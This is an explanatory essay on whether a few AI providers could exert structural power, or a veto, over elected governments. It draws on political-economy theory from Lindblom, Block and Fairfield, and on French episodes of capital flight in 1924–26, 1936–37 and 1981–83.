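# Could a few AI providers hold a structural veto over elected governments?

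## What would a structural veto over a government be?

Businesses influence governments in two broad ways. They gain what political scientists call instrumental power by taking part in politics, for example by lobbying, donating to campaigns or hiring former officials. They have structural power when a government depends on something they control, most often the investment that keeps its voters in work. Structural power can affect policy even when a business asks for nothing. A structural veto is structural power strong enough to make a government drop, or never propose, a policy it has the legal authority and the votes to pass. Charles Lindblom and other theorists developed the idea of structural power in the 1970s with investors in mind, and the companies that sell advanced AI are newer candidates for holding it.

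In an invented example, the parliament of a mid-sized democracy has a majority for a law that would make AI developers pay for the damage their models do. The bill is drafted, and most voters support it in polls. No company has lobbied against it or even written to the ministry. But the finance minister knows that a foreign cloud company is choosing a site for a large data centre. She also knows that the country's hospitals and tax office rely on models from two foreign developers, who might not release their next models in a country where they could be sued. She asks the justice minister to leave the bill out of this year's legislative programme. He does, and the companies never learn that the bill existed.

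### What the minister was afraid of

The political scientist Tasha Fairfield studied why Latin American governments so often fail to tax the rich. Her book *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* describes structural power as "investment power" and instrumental power as "political power". If policymakers expect a reform to make firms invest less or move their capital abroad, they may rule it out to protect growth and jobs. Firms do not need to organise or take political action for this to happen. Each looks after its own profits, and policymakers anticipate how it will respond.

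Whether the companies' power in the invented case is structural depends on what the minister feared, not just on the companies' silence. In her earlier doctoral work, *The Politics of Revenue-Raising Tax Reform in Latin America* (2010), Fairfield points out that a government may also shelve a reform because it expects a hard political fight, and she counts that as instrumental power even if the fight never starts. If the minister had feared a year of television advertisements against her party, the power would have been instrumental, even though the companies would have been just as quiet.

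Structural and instrumental power also reinforce each other. Businesses regularly warn that a reform will hurt investment, and policymakers regularly disbelieve them. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, argues that media access, technical expertise and close relationships with officials make such warnings more likely to be taken seriously. If our minister fears losing the data centre because of a report the industry paid for two years ago, lobbying contributed to the result. But spending on instrumental power doesn't always get businesses what they want. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a Politico report that by June 2026, AI executives who had backed Donald Trump's deregulation agenda were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed.

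An open threat is harder to classify. Suppose the cloud company had announced that it would not build until parliament withdrew the bill. Fairfield's test is whether the company would have stayed away anyway. If the law makes the data centre a bad investment, the power is structural. If the data centre would still be profitable, and the company gives up the income to change the law, this is a capital strike, which she classes as instrumental power, like strikes by workers. The distinction matters because a government facing a strike can try to wait until the strikers tire of losing money. The strikes she describes involve many firms, each tempted to resume business without the others. Waiting may work less well against a single large AI company, which doesn't depend on other firms to keep the strike going. Even a deliberate threat gets its force from the government's dependence on the company,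 so it too can end in a structural veto.

In the study of international politics, "structural power" has a different meaning from the one used here. Susan Strange used the term for the power to shape the frameworks within which others act, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies her sense to the control of AI's infrastructure, finance and rules. AI companies have a good deal of this power. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) observes that private firms decide what frontier AI they build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when they release it. A company can make all of these decisions without stopping any law.

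### Three conditions

This use of "veto" goes back to the sociologist Fred Block, who wrote in 1977 that capitalists, through their investment decisions, "have a veto over state policies" (reprinted in Block 1987, *Revising state theory*). He meant a general pressure that discourages governments from doing anything that would lower the rate of investment. To decide whether a particular government has met a veto on a particular law, we need a narrower definition with three conditions: the government had the authority and support to act, it held back because of what it expected providers to do, and it would have acted had it depended on them less.

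The condition about authority and support excludes bills that die because not enough people want them, which is the most common reason bills die. It also excludes a liability law that a constitutional court would strike down.

A veto can rest on a mistaken expectation. The cloud company might have built its data centre even with the liability law. Economists often disagree about how investors will respond to a reform, and Fairfield stresses that policy depends on what the policymaker believes. A government can also make the opposite mistake. It may announce the reform expecting no trouble, then withdraw the bill or repeal the law when investment falls. That would still satisfy the condition, only later and in public. Fairfield also lists priorities that can outweigh the fear of losing investment, among them redistribution, restoring the public finances and calming public protests.

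The remaining condition is that the government would have acted if it had depended less on the providers. This is the hardest condition to establish, and careless accounts leave it out. Our minister may also have thought the bill was badly drafted, or wanted the parliamentary time for her budget. If she would have dropped the bill anyway, the providers did not veto it.

The political influence of business can be mistaken for structural power, as Chile shows. In 2009 its corporate tax rate was 17 per cent, lower than anywhere else in the region except Paraguay, and governments had attempted only marginal increases. Fairfield found that business had weak structural power over the corporate tax, and that the obstacle was a cohesive business community with close ties to right-wing parties that were strong in the Senate. Less dependence on private investment would not have removed that obstacle.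 Argentina raised its corporate rate in steps from 20 to 35 per cent after 1991, even though capital could easily leave the country.

Some scholars have doubted that anyone can observe a reform that no government proposed. Fairfield asked the people who had decided against such reforms. Her dissertation covers 82 tax proposals in 48 reform packages. She also used interviews and documents to reconstruct cases in which officials wanted a reform but chose not to propose it. Interviews are imperfect evidence, since a politician who never wanted a law has reason to blame investors for its absence. They are more convincing when a similar government that had a second supplier, or needed the investment less, went ahead with a similar law.

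### Price, delay, dilution, blocking

Most business influence stops well short of a veto. At the weakest level, a country that depends on a provider can pass a liability law, but it loses the provider's data centre or pays a subsidy to keep it. At the next level, the provider delays the law, so that it takes effect three years later than planned. Above that, the provider dilutes the law by securing a cap on damages or an exemption for the largest models. Only the strongest level, where the provider blocks the law entirely, is a veto. The line between dilution and blocking is not perfectly sharp, since a cap so low that no victim would bother to sue amounts to having no law, but most cases fall clearly on one side.

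Chile's 2014 tax reform is an example of dilution. President Michelle Bachelet wanted to tax the wealthiest to pay for education. In Fairfield's account, the mass student protests of 2011 and 2012 had already broken what she calls business's "implicit veto" over tax policy, which made the bill possible. But the students did not mobilise for the bill itself, business warned of a slowdown, and the government gave way on core parts of the bill, though a reform still passed. Counting every concession of this sort as a veto would make the term too broad to be useful.

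The study of constitutions makes a similar distinction. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines veto players as the individuals or bodies that must agree to a change in policy. Among state institutions, Tsebelis counts only those with a formal veto, so he excludes Britain's upper house, which can delay a bill but not block it permanently. But he allows that powerful interest groups can be considered veto players in the areas that concern them, and perhaps the army too. A structural veto would be this informal kind. A bill vetoed by a president has no legal force unless the legislature overrides the veto, whereas our invented parliament could pass its liability law whenever it was willing to bear the consequences.

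### Capture, coups and refused contracts

People most often confuse a structural veto with regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, an outcome that arises without industry influence is not capture, even if industry benefits, so the invented case falls outside it. The paper identifies 15 mechanisms of influence, such as advocacy, donations and the hiring of former officials. Of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed for it, 15 mentioned agenda-setting and 13 mentioned advocacy. The list of mechanisms also includes private threats, so a company that quietly warned the minister off could be guilty of capture and hold a structural veto at once. Capture is by definition bad for the public, whereas a structural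 veto is objectionable because the wrong people decide, whether the law it blocks is wise or foolish.

A structural veto is also much less than a seizure of power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes scenarios, including coups, in which AI lets a small group disempower the majority of people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Under a structural veto, the government stays in office, elections continue, and the provider cannot make anyone pass a law it wants. A veto over one policy can also end when a second supplier becomes available. Structural vetoes and extreme power concentration could still be connected, because Stead and Hobbs also worry about companies that use control of indispensable AI infrastructure to resist governance.

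Finally, a supplier may refuse a contract. A developer that will not sell its model to the police denies one product to one agency, which can buy another or do the work differently. The refusal becomes a veto only if no tolerable substitute exists and the government abandons the policy for which it wanted the product. The same test applies to the dispute between the developer Anthropic and the Pentagon, which Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot".

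### Who the providers are, and what they could withhold

An AI provider is a company that sells access to advanced AI models or to the cloud computing they run on. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most customers use these over the internet and pay as they go. Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep running without the developer's help. The big cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs. Google also develops frontier models.

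AI providers depend on chip suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a supply chain in which one link cannot replace another: Nvidia supplies the leading AI chips and their software, TSMC of Taiwan is central to manufacturing the chips, a few Korean and American firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML holds a unique position in supplying the machines that print the finest circuits. A finance ministry seldom buys from these firms, but it would still notice a shortage or an export ban through its cloud company. For most countries, nearly the whole chain lies abroad. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that these countries therefore keep their access only as long as foreign companies find it worth selling to them and foreign regulators allow it.

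The most obvious thing these companies could withhold is investment, which is also the closest to the classic theory. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, suggest that where an economy depends heavily on technology companies, AI firms could deter strict oversight just by threatening to relocate. That assumes the government wants the investment, which has become doubtful in the United States at least. Hindustan Times' *Politicians Who Once Championed Data Centers Are Now Bashing Them* (2026) names Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania among the governors who are slowing data centre construction as anger over AI spreads. Abbott had appeared with Google's chief executive only the previous November, on the day the company announced a $40 billion investment in Texan data centres. After the elections of November 2026, Curi (2026), in *Tech giants turn to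 cash, concessions for AI rebrand*, put the score at 43–1 against data centres and described an industry scrambling to offer voters a better deal. A minister whose voters oppose data centres might welcome a cloud company's decision to go elsewhere.

Service gives AI providers a different kind of leverage from investment. Fairfield extends structural power beyond investment to firms' other normal activities, such as delivering inputs and selling goods. AI providers can restrict their service by rationing scarce capacity, changing their terms, or declining to serve a country at all. A hospital that relies on a model would have problems within hours of losing it, whereas a decision not to build a data centre reduces employment some years later. The severity of the disruption depends on the switching cost, which is the money, time and lost performance involved in moving to another provider.

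The company loses too. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, treats structural power as mutual dependence, because large firms need access to markets that states regulate. He also warns against assuming that this power works automatically. Singh and Reuel list many actions states can take against AI firms, including fines, antitrust cases, export controls and cutting a company off from the electricity grid.

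A company can also draw on its users' loyalty without withholding anything. If millions of voters rely on an AI assistant every day, a politician may hesitate to pass a law that could take it away from them. This is platform power, and it complicates the condition that the government had the support to act, because angry users can withdraw that support. If they dislike the liability law itself, the minister who drops it is only listening to the electorate. But if they approve of the law and fear losing the assistant, she is constrained by their dependence on the provider as well as her own.

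## How can business constrain a government without lobbying it?

In the invented case, a finance minister gave up a popular law because of what companies might do, though none of them had asked her to. Theorists have argued since the 1940s that ministers in capitalist countries are often in the same position. A government needs a reasonably healthy economy to stay in office. The economy depends on private investment, which the government cannot compel. Investors put in less when they expect a policy to reduce their profits. Officials know this, so they avoid such policies. Each step is plausible but can fail, and most of the later debate is about when.

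### Why officials need investors

Fred Block described an investors' veto in his 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. He argues that officials of any political persuasion need a working economy, because when economic activity falls, tax receipts fall, the state finds it harder to borrow, and voters turn against a government that presides over unemployment and shortages. Private investors largely determine the level of economic activity, so they can badly harm a government just by investing less.

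Block thought this constraint arises without investors planning it. Each firm considers wages, the size of its market, and the general climate, including whether taxes are likely to rise, whether the country is stable, and how far officials interfere. He calls the sum of these judgements business confidence. It is a crude measure because it reflects each firm's worries about its own profits rather than a view of what capitalism needs in the long run. Confidence can fall in response to reforms that would eventually help business, and it recovers when a government restores order, even by brutal means.

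Block describes a typical sequence, drawn from several twentieth-century cases. A left-of-centre party wins an election on a programme of major reforms. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the currency. The new government can calm them by dropping its programme. If it carries on instead, prices rise, money leaves the country and foreign lenders hold back. The government then imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange, which frighten domestic firms into cutting investment. Unemployment rises, shops run short of goods and the government's popularity collapses. It either retreats or loses power, sometimes to the army. Conspiracies against such governments do happen, but Block considers them basically superfluous, because ordinary business caution is enough.

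In *The Market as Prison* (1982; reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers, *The Political Economy*), Charles Lindblom points out that market societies leave many essential public tasks, such as organising the workforce, to business people. A government can command its own officials, but it cannot simply tell firms to invest. It has to induce them, and any reform that business people dislike weakens the inducement. Such a reform therefore leads to job losses without anyone having decided to punish the reformers, an effect Lindblom calls an "automatic punishing recoil".

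Other groups can hurt a society too. Railway workers can paralyse a country, but only occasionally and only if they organise. A manager who cancels an expansion because she expects stricter pollution rules is just doing her job. In the town where Lindblom lived, a chemical plant gave off foul-smelling fumes that stung the eyes. Both the town and the state were reluctant to stop it because they feared the plant would move away. Even before there is a law, talk of a reform may be enough to make firms cautious.

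In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom writes that an official who grants business a privileged position "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so", a passage Blokland quotes in *Politics is no Match for Business*. Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state that had lost about a million inhabitants since reunification. The project meant clearing 300 hectares of forest and moving a railway station two kilometres. The state's economy minister tweeted aerial photographs of the site. He had also told an interviewer that Elon Musk had promised him to respect German labour law, which led one commenter to ask whether this wasn't obvious. But environmental tests and residents' objections held up the permits, and the factory opened in March 2022, eight months after production was supposed to start. Musk also met several ministers in person, so Brandenburg's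 eagerness is not a pure case of structural power.

Block and Lindblom both had in mind many firms reacting at once. A single AI provider could put Block's two pressures on officials even if investment did not fall. If a tax office lost the model it uses to process returns, the government would have trouble collecting revenue and keeping voters' support.

### When a government can do without investors

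In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), decades before Block and Lindblom wrote, the Polish economist Michał Kalecki asked why big business had opposed government spending to create jobs during the depression of the 1930s, when the spending would have raised profits too. Part of his answer was that business leaders feared losing influence. As long as employment depends on the "state of confidence", a government must avoid anything that might upset investors. Business loses some of that influence if the government learns to create jobs itself by building schools and hospitals. Kalecki thought that the doctrine of "sound finance", under which governments should balance their budgets, served to keep them dependent on business confidence. Among other reasons for the opposition, he cited employers' fear that workers would be harder to discipline if they no longer feared being sacked.

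He also predicted that governments would spend in a slump, and that industry and people living on interest would press them to cut the deficit once the economy recovered. He thought something similar had happened in the United States in 1937 and 1938. So business may have to lobby to keep the power it has without lobbying. By the same reasoning, AI providers might have more to fear from a good public alternative than from any single regulation, because the alternative would weaken their bargaining position in every later dispute.

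Block found that the investors' veto stops working in major wars, deep depressions and periods of postwar reconstruction. In a war, the state controls the movement of capital across its borders, military orders keep factories busy, and disrupting the economy would look unpatriotic. In a depression, investment is already so low that threatening to cut it further has much less effect, and voters are demanding action. He used these exceptions to explain how the state grew so much in the twentieth century despite the veto. But if the government revives the economy, investors regain their power over it. Business then campaigns to undo the reforms made during the crisis, and officials give up some of them to protect the rest.

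### A tax that leaves investment alone

A government that depends on private investment may still have a good deal of freedom. *Social Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2025) distinguishes a weak version of the dependence thesis from a strong one. The weak version, which it calls hardly disputable, is that a capitalist economy cannot run for long without profits, so there are some limits on how it can divide its income. That still leaves a wide range of possible divisions. The strong version is that the economy has a particular equilibrium division between wages and profits, and that any attempt to give workers more than this makes capitalists cut investment and brings on a downturn.

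In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined the thesis with a formal model. They concluded that it is false once suitable taxes and transfers are in force, because almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is then compatible with continued investment. One way to achieve this is to tax the profits that owners take out of a firm and exempt those they reinvest.

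Suppose a firm makes a profit of 100, of which its owners reinvest 40 and take out 60 to spend. Each 10 they invest brings in 12 a year later, a return of 20 per cent. If the return were below 15 per cent, they would rather spend the money now.

Suppose the government already has a 50 per cent tax on whatever the owners take out. If they invest 10, they avoid 5 in tax, so they give up only 5 of spending. A year later they take out the 12, pay 6 in tax and keep 6, which is still a return of 20 per cent on the 5 they gave up. The tax halves both the gain from investing and its cost, so they have no reason to invest less and go on reinvesting 40. The government collects 30 of the 60 they take out and can pass it on to wage earners.

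Under an ordinary tax on all profits, by contrast, the owners pay whether they reinvest or not, so they invest money that the government has already taxed. If they invest 10 and earn 2, the government takes 1 and they end up with 11. That 10 per cent return is below the 15 per cent they insist on, so they stop investing. Kalecki had noticed in a footnote that the design of a tax affects investment in this way. He argued that an annual tax on every kind of wealth would not discourage anyone from building a factory, because people would pay the same tax if they kept the money in cash or government bonds.

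The tax can reduce investment before it takes effect. Suppose the owners can still take out profits tax-free this year but expect the 50 per cent tax to apply from next year. Investing 10 now costs them the full 10, because there is no tax to avoid yet, and next year they will keep only 6 of the 12. They would do better to take the money out now. Even if they see only a one-in-five chance of the tax, they can expect to get back 10.8, a return of 8 per cent, which is still too low for them to invest. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore concluded that the state may depend on capital in a dynamic sense, because a policy that would not reduce investment once in force can reduce it while investors are waiting for it.

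Democracies usually discuss a new tax publicly long before it takes effect. Parties put it in their manifestos, ministries consult on it and parliaments debate it for months. A government can shorten this wait by backdating the tax to the day it was announced, or it can subsidise firms that invest in the meantime. But it can hardly hide its plans from investors without also hiding them from voters. Investment is also likely to fall just when the government is trying to win support, so its opponents can present the fall as an early sign of what the tax will do.

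If an AI provider puts a data centre on hold while parliament debates a liability law, a minister should treat the delay as evidence that the company dislikes uncertainty or would prefer to build under the old rules. The delay is much weaker evidence of whether it would build once the law was in force.

### Business often loses

The political scientist David Vogel criticised the theory in 1987. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) summarises his objection as a lack of evidence that business always and everywhere got what it wanted. In the early 1970s, for example, Congress had passed demanding laws on air pollution, workplace safety and consumer products, often against strong opposition from industry. Lindblom himself, according to Blokland, had the impression in 1977 that business had been slowly losing privileges for decades.

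Lindblom did not claim that business always wins. *The Market as Prison* describes change as "repressed, not wholly stopped", and notes that governments sometimes reduce the recoil by giving business something in return, such as the loan guarantees that Washington gave the carmaker Chrysler. But if every defeat for business is taken to show that it didn't mind much or was compensated, no defeat can count against the theory. Later researchers had a better answer, which was to treat structural power as variable and look for what makes it stronger or weaker.

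*Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), by Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, examines this constraint in the American welfare state. Before the 1930s, social policy was mainly a matter for the individual states. A state that made employers pay for unemployment insurance had to worry that they would move to a state that did not. By the end of 1934, only Wisconsin had passed such a law. The Depression then moved the decision to Washington, and few employers could leave the whole country. The Social Security Act of 1935 put a federal payroll tax on employers and let them offset most of it against what they paid into a state unemployment scheme, so a state that refused to set one up no longer saved its employers much money. Firms could still move between states, but moving no longer got them out of paying.

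The exit option can also differ between firms in the same industry, as *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, 2014) showed. During the financial crisis of October 2008, both governments wanted to put public capital into all their big banks, including healthy ones, because if only weak banks took the money, taking it would mark a bank as weak. The US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, summoned the heads of nine large banks and pressed them to accept. Some did not want the money, but they all took it because their future earnings depended on the American market and they could not risk falling out with its regulators.

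In London, HSBC refused, and the plan for an industry-wide rescue failed. HSBC had its headquarters in Britain but earned most of its revenue elsewhere, so the British government had much less to threaten it with. The government ended up with large stakes in the weaker banks and none in the healthy ones. The American banks had less structural power than HSBC on this occasion because they earned a larger share of their revenue at home, despite Wall Street's reputation for running Washington.

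Culpepper and Reinke count HSBC's refusal to take part as structural power, even though the bank used that power deliberately. Fairfield's test might class some deliberate refusals as instrumental power instead. Under either label, HSBC could refuse because it needed Britain less than Britain needed its participation.

### How politics opens and closes exits

Companies' mobility can limit a government's freedom, but Farrell and Newman (2015) argue in *Structuring Power* that governments also influence that mobility. In their account, exit options result from political struggles, and both regulators and businesses try to shape them. A government can do this by extending the reach of its own rules or by working to change the rules of other countries. Farrell and Newman illustrate the argument with privacy regulation and accountancy standards.

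When firms can move abroad, a tax that does not discourage investment in general can still drive away a particular project. In the tax example, the owners invested as much under a well-designed tax as under no tax, but they were not choosing between countries. Suppose the firm needs only one new plant and could build it at home or abroad. At home, with the tax, the owners would give up 5 and get back 6, a gain of 1. In a country with no such tax, they would give up 10 and get back 12, a gain of 2. The percentage return is the same in both places, but since they can build only one plant, they would prefer the larger gain abroad.

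The home government could respond by taxing its own residents on what they earn from the foreign plant, which would extend the reach of its rules. It could also persuade the other country to adopt a similar tax. Or, if the firm wants to sell to customers at home, the government could apply its rules to the sale instead of the factory. European privacy law already does something like this. It covers many foreign companies that offer services to people in the European Union, so a company that still serves them can't escape the law by moving its headquarters to California.

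Parliament could write the hypothetical liability law to make developers responsible for harm their models do in the country, wherever they trained the models. A developer could then avoid the law only by giving up its customers there, which would usually cost it more than moving an office. Whether a threat to leave the market would be credible is a separate question. Businesses can also create new exit options by persuading enough governments to promise not to regulate foreign suppliers.

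### Deference, agreement and successful lobbying

This kind of power works through what officials expect, so it can leave very little evidence. If a ministry drops a bill that business disliked, the minister may have feared losing investment (an anticipated reaction), thought the bill was bad, or been persuaded by a lobbyist. An outsider who knows only that the bill was dropped cannot tell which of these happened, or whether more than one did.

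Researchers have often tried to separate business power from simple agreement by looking only at cases of real conflict. Under the usual test, as Culpepper and Thelen describe it, what business wants must push "against substantial opposition in government or in public opinion". This excludes many cases of simple agreement, but also most cases of platform power, in which the public sides with the company. The test also doesn't settle where opinions come from. Lindblom suspected that business had helped to form the views that voters expressed as their own. Mobil Oil paid for an advertisement in The New York Times attacking his book, according to The New York Review of Books (1978). If such campaigns work, what looks like agreement may be the result of instrumental power that business used earlier.

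Hacker and Pierson warned against taking employers' support for a reform at face value. Some American employers publicly supported social insurance in the 1930s, and historians have taken this as a sign that business wanted it or even designed it. But employers who believe a law is coming may support the mildest version available, so their statements reflect their chances of stopping it as well as their real preferences. A researcher needs to know what employers wanted before the law looked likely.

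### Warnings that may be bluffs

Lindblom conceded that business people often predict dire consequences from regulations that they know they can live with. A firm usually knows better than the government how much a law would hurt it, and has a reason to exaggerate. Patrick Bernhagen and Thomas Bräuninger studied this problem in *Structural Power and Public Policy* (2005) using a signalling model, a game in which one player has to guess what the other knows from a message that may be false. Lobbying and structural power are connected in such a model, because the government's dependence on business gives it a reason to listen to the warning.

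In a simplified game with invented numbers, a government wants to pass a law that is worth 10 points to it if the affected company stays in the country. If the company leaves, the government loses 20 points overall. The government believes that 20% of such companies would really leave, so the law is worth 4 points on average, and without further information the government will pass it. If companies lose nothing by giving a warning, all of them will say they are going to leave, so the government learns nothing and passes the law anyway.

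Now suppose that a company loses 6 points if it stays under the law, and another 3 if it had sworn to leave, because people stop believing it. In equilibrium, all 20 companies that would leave give a warning, and so do 40 of the 80 that would stay. Only a third of the warnings are true, which makes the government indifferent between passing the law and dropping it. The government gives way to a third of the warnings. At that rate, a bluffer's expected gain equals its expected loss, so only some of the companies that would stay choose to bluff.

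Out of 100 such cases, the government drops the law 20 times. In about 13 of these, the company would have stayed anyway, so the government gave up the law because of an empty threat and will probably never find out. In about 13 other cases, it passes the law after a true warning and loses the company. Whether a newspaper judges ministers to be reckless or timid could therefore depend on which of these cases it looks at.

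The government doesn't necessarily benefit when a company has more to lose from being caught bluffing. If the company loses 12 points instead of 3 when it is caught, the government gives way to two-thirds of the warnings, but the share that are false stays the same. A company with a reputation to lose is more persuasive, which makes bluffing more attractive if it can get away with it. Being able to check the warnings does help. A finance ministry that can estimate the company's costs itself, or find out what the company did when another country passed a similar law, depends less on the company's word.

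These checks can also help explain why a government dropped a bill. If ministers feared losing investment, their papers should show that they wanted the law first and became worried about companies later. The same government should also become more willing to regulate when a second supplier appears, even if the industry lobbies as hard as before. If lobbying was the cause, the result should depend more on who had access to ministers and what ministers were told. Governments that depend equally on the industry should also act differently where its lobby is weak. If ministers agreed with business, becoming less dependent on the industry should not change their position.

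Detecting a bluff also requires comparing what a company said it would do with what it did after the government passed the law anyway. A company that stays after threatening to leave was probably bluffing, unless the government quietly gave it something in the meantime. Threats that made a government back down are the hardest to check, because the company never had to act on them.

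## What happened when investors withheld capital from elected governments?

The theory of business confidence rests heavily on a few historical episodes, three of them French. In the theory, firms put off building factories, which reduces jobs and government revenue over a year or two. Most of the governments in these episodes got into trouble faster, because savers stopped lending to the state or moved their money abroad, and a treasury that has to repay a loan this month can't wait for the next election. But historians disagree about how much investors caused the policy retreats that followed, and some of the governments lacked the votes for the policies they gave up.

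### The capital levy in France, 1924–26

In May 1924 a left-wing alliance called the Cartel des Gauches won the French parliamentary election. France had borrowed heavily to fight the First World War and to rebuild afterwards. The Socialists wanted to pay off much of the debt with a capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth. In July, 22 deputies proposed taking 15 per cent of the value of land and 20 per cent of other assets. The larger Radical party, which was moderate despite its name, was divided over the idea.

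Investors could hurt this government quickly because so much of its debt was short-term. Makinen and Woodward, in *Some Neglected Monetary Aspects of the Poincare Stabilization of 1926*, describe how the Treasury continuously sold "national defence bills" at fixed interest rates, for terms of between a month and a year. Savers held about 56 billion francs of them in 1924, and could get cash simply by letting a bill mature and not buying another. A further 22 billion francs of longer-term debt fell due in 1925. When savers asked for their money back, the Treasury had to get it from the Bank of France, and the law capped the value of the banknotes the Bank could issue.

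By 1926 savers had cut their holdings of the bills to 44.5 billion francs. Advances to the state, mostly from the Bank, had risen from 27.5 billion to more than 41 billion. In October 1924 the Bank secretly exceeded its limit of 41 billion francs in banknotes. *Les faux bilans de la Banque de France dans les années 1920* (Blancheton, 2005) shows that the Bank's officials had been falsifying its weekly accounts since March 1924, before the Cartel took office. The premier, Édouard Herriot, learned of this in December and let them continue. On 9 April 1925 the Bank published the true figure, 43 billion, and the Senate brought Herriot down the next day.

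Under his successor, deputies rejected a Socialist amendment for a capital levy by 340 votes to 210, according to Time's *Treasury Bill*, but the Radicals revived the idea that autumn. In *Threat of a Capital Levy, Expected Devaluation and Interest Rates in France*, Hautcoeur and Sicsic (1998) tried to measure how much the threat added to French interest rates. Their example was a government bond that paid 3 francs a year, or 2.55 francs after income tax. If the state valued the bond at 50 francs and collected a 20 per cent levy over five years, the owner would owe 2 francs a year and keep only 55 centimes. Buyers who expected this would pay less for the bond, and a lower price means a higher interest rate.

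From mid-1925 to mid-1926, bond prices implied a five-year interest rate of 16.1 per cent in France and 7.4 per cent in Britain. Hautcoeur and Sicsic found that the levy could explain 3.5 percentage points of the difference, or about 40 per cent. The calculation assumes that investors were sure the levy was coming, so the real effect may have been smaller.

The Cartel's later governments could not agree on the levy or on a substitute. Between May and July 1926, the price of a pound rose from 140 francs to 200. Power then passed to Raymond Poincaré, a fiscal conservative. *Le « miracle Poincaré » et la confiance hiérarchique à l’aune de théories gramsciennes* (Pinsard, 2016) reports that the franc rose by 20 per cent against the pound within three days of the news that he had accepted office. Poincaré raised many taxes but cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 30 per cent.

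Savers may have had other reasons to cash in their bills. Makinen and Woodward point out that the budget deficit had almost disappeared by 1925. They blame the Treasury for still paying 4 per cent on three-month bills when investors could earn more elsewhere. Hautcoeur and Sicsic doubt that ordinary savers had anywhere better to put money for three months, since France had no real market in private short-term debt.

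Makinen and Woodward also argue that the conservative Senate would never have passed the levy. If so, it failed for lack of votes, not because of an investor veto. Investors also did not flee only from left-wing governments. The franc had lost almost 40 per cent of its value between September 1923 and February 1924, when Poincaré himself was premier.

### The Popular Front, 1936–37

The Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Radicals and Communists, won the French election of April and May 1936. Its premier, Léon Blum, wanted a 40-hour week, paid holidays, higher wages and more public spending without devaluing the franc. France was one of the last countries to keep its currency at a fixed value in gold. Britain and the United States had already let their currencies fall, so French exports were expensive and many people expected the franc to follow. Anyone who moved money to London before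 a devaluation could buy more francs with it afterwards, so even Blum's supporters had a financial reason to move theirs.

Investors moved money out of France from March to September 1936, with a pause in July. The Spectator (1936) reported in June that the arrival of a Socialist government had made the flight worse. Blum's finance minister, Vincent Auriol, estimated that month that £338 million of French capital had gone abroad since January 1935, according to United Press Association's *France's Finances*. More than a year of that period came before the election, so Blum's programme cannot explain all of the outflow.

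Blum devalued in September after all, and early in 1937 he announced a pause in his reforms. These measures brought only brief relief. In June the Bank of France raised its lending rate to banks from 4 to 6 per cent, which Time called a "panic rate". The Senate then refused Blum emergency powers over finance, and he resigned. Workers kept their paid holidays, but later governments loosened the 40-hour week.

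Fear of war may explain much of the capital flight. German troops reoccupied the Rhineland, on the French border, on 7 March 1936, several weeks before the election. Hallwood, MacDonald and Marsh (2007), in *Did Impending War in Europe Help Destroy the Gold Bloc in 1936?*, cite a contemporary report of bank runs in northern and north-eastern France that month, and capital outflows were especially heavy in April. They add that in 1937 money returned to the Netherlands and Switzerland, which had left the gold standard just after France, but not to France, which had more to fear from Germany. However, France was also the only one of the three with a Popular Front government, and Hallwood and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of Blum's victory is difficult to separate from that of German rearmament.

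### Mitterrand's turn to austerity, 1981–83

François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981, promising to put employment first. According to Citéco, an economics museum in Paris, his government nationalised banks and industrial firms, raised welfare benefits, cut the working week to 39 hours, added a fifth week of paid holiday, lowered the retirement age to 60 and taxed large fortunes. It also increased public spending to stimulate the economy.

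Investors moved two billion francs a day out of France, according to the New Statesman, and companies held back spending in what the magazine calls an "investment strike". The European Monetary System tied the franc to the German mark, so the authorities had to spend foreign currency to support it. By March 1983 they had devalued it three times.

*The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was* (Fulla, 2023) uses government archives to show that Mitterrand retreated gradually, not suddenly in March 1983 as the popular version has it. In October 1981, five months after Mitterrand took office, his finance minister, Jacques Delors, froze 15 billion francs of spending. A first austerity plan followed in June 1982. At a meeting in Brussels in March 1983, West Germany agreed to raise the value of the mark by 5.5 per cent, so France had to lower the franc by only 2.5 per cent. In exchange, Delors announced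 measures to cut domestic demand by 65 billion francs.

So the government stopped trying to reach full employment through public spending. It kept the social reforms of 1981 and continued to raise benefits for people who lost their jobs when old industries closed. The banks and factories stayed publicly owned until a right-wing government began selling them after the 1986 election.

Some of the pressure on the franc had little to do with investors' politics. The stimulus was worth about 1 per cent of GDP, half the size of the one a right-wing government had tried in 1975. But the French economy grew by 2.5 per cent in 1982 while West Germany's shrank, so France bought more imports without selling many more exports. High American interest rates also made borrowing expensive. Mitterrand could have taken the franc out of the European Monetary System, as some of his allies wanted, but he thought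 France's place in Europe and its relations with West Germany mattered more.

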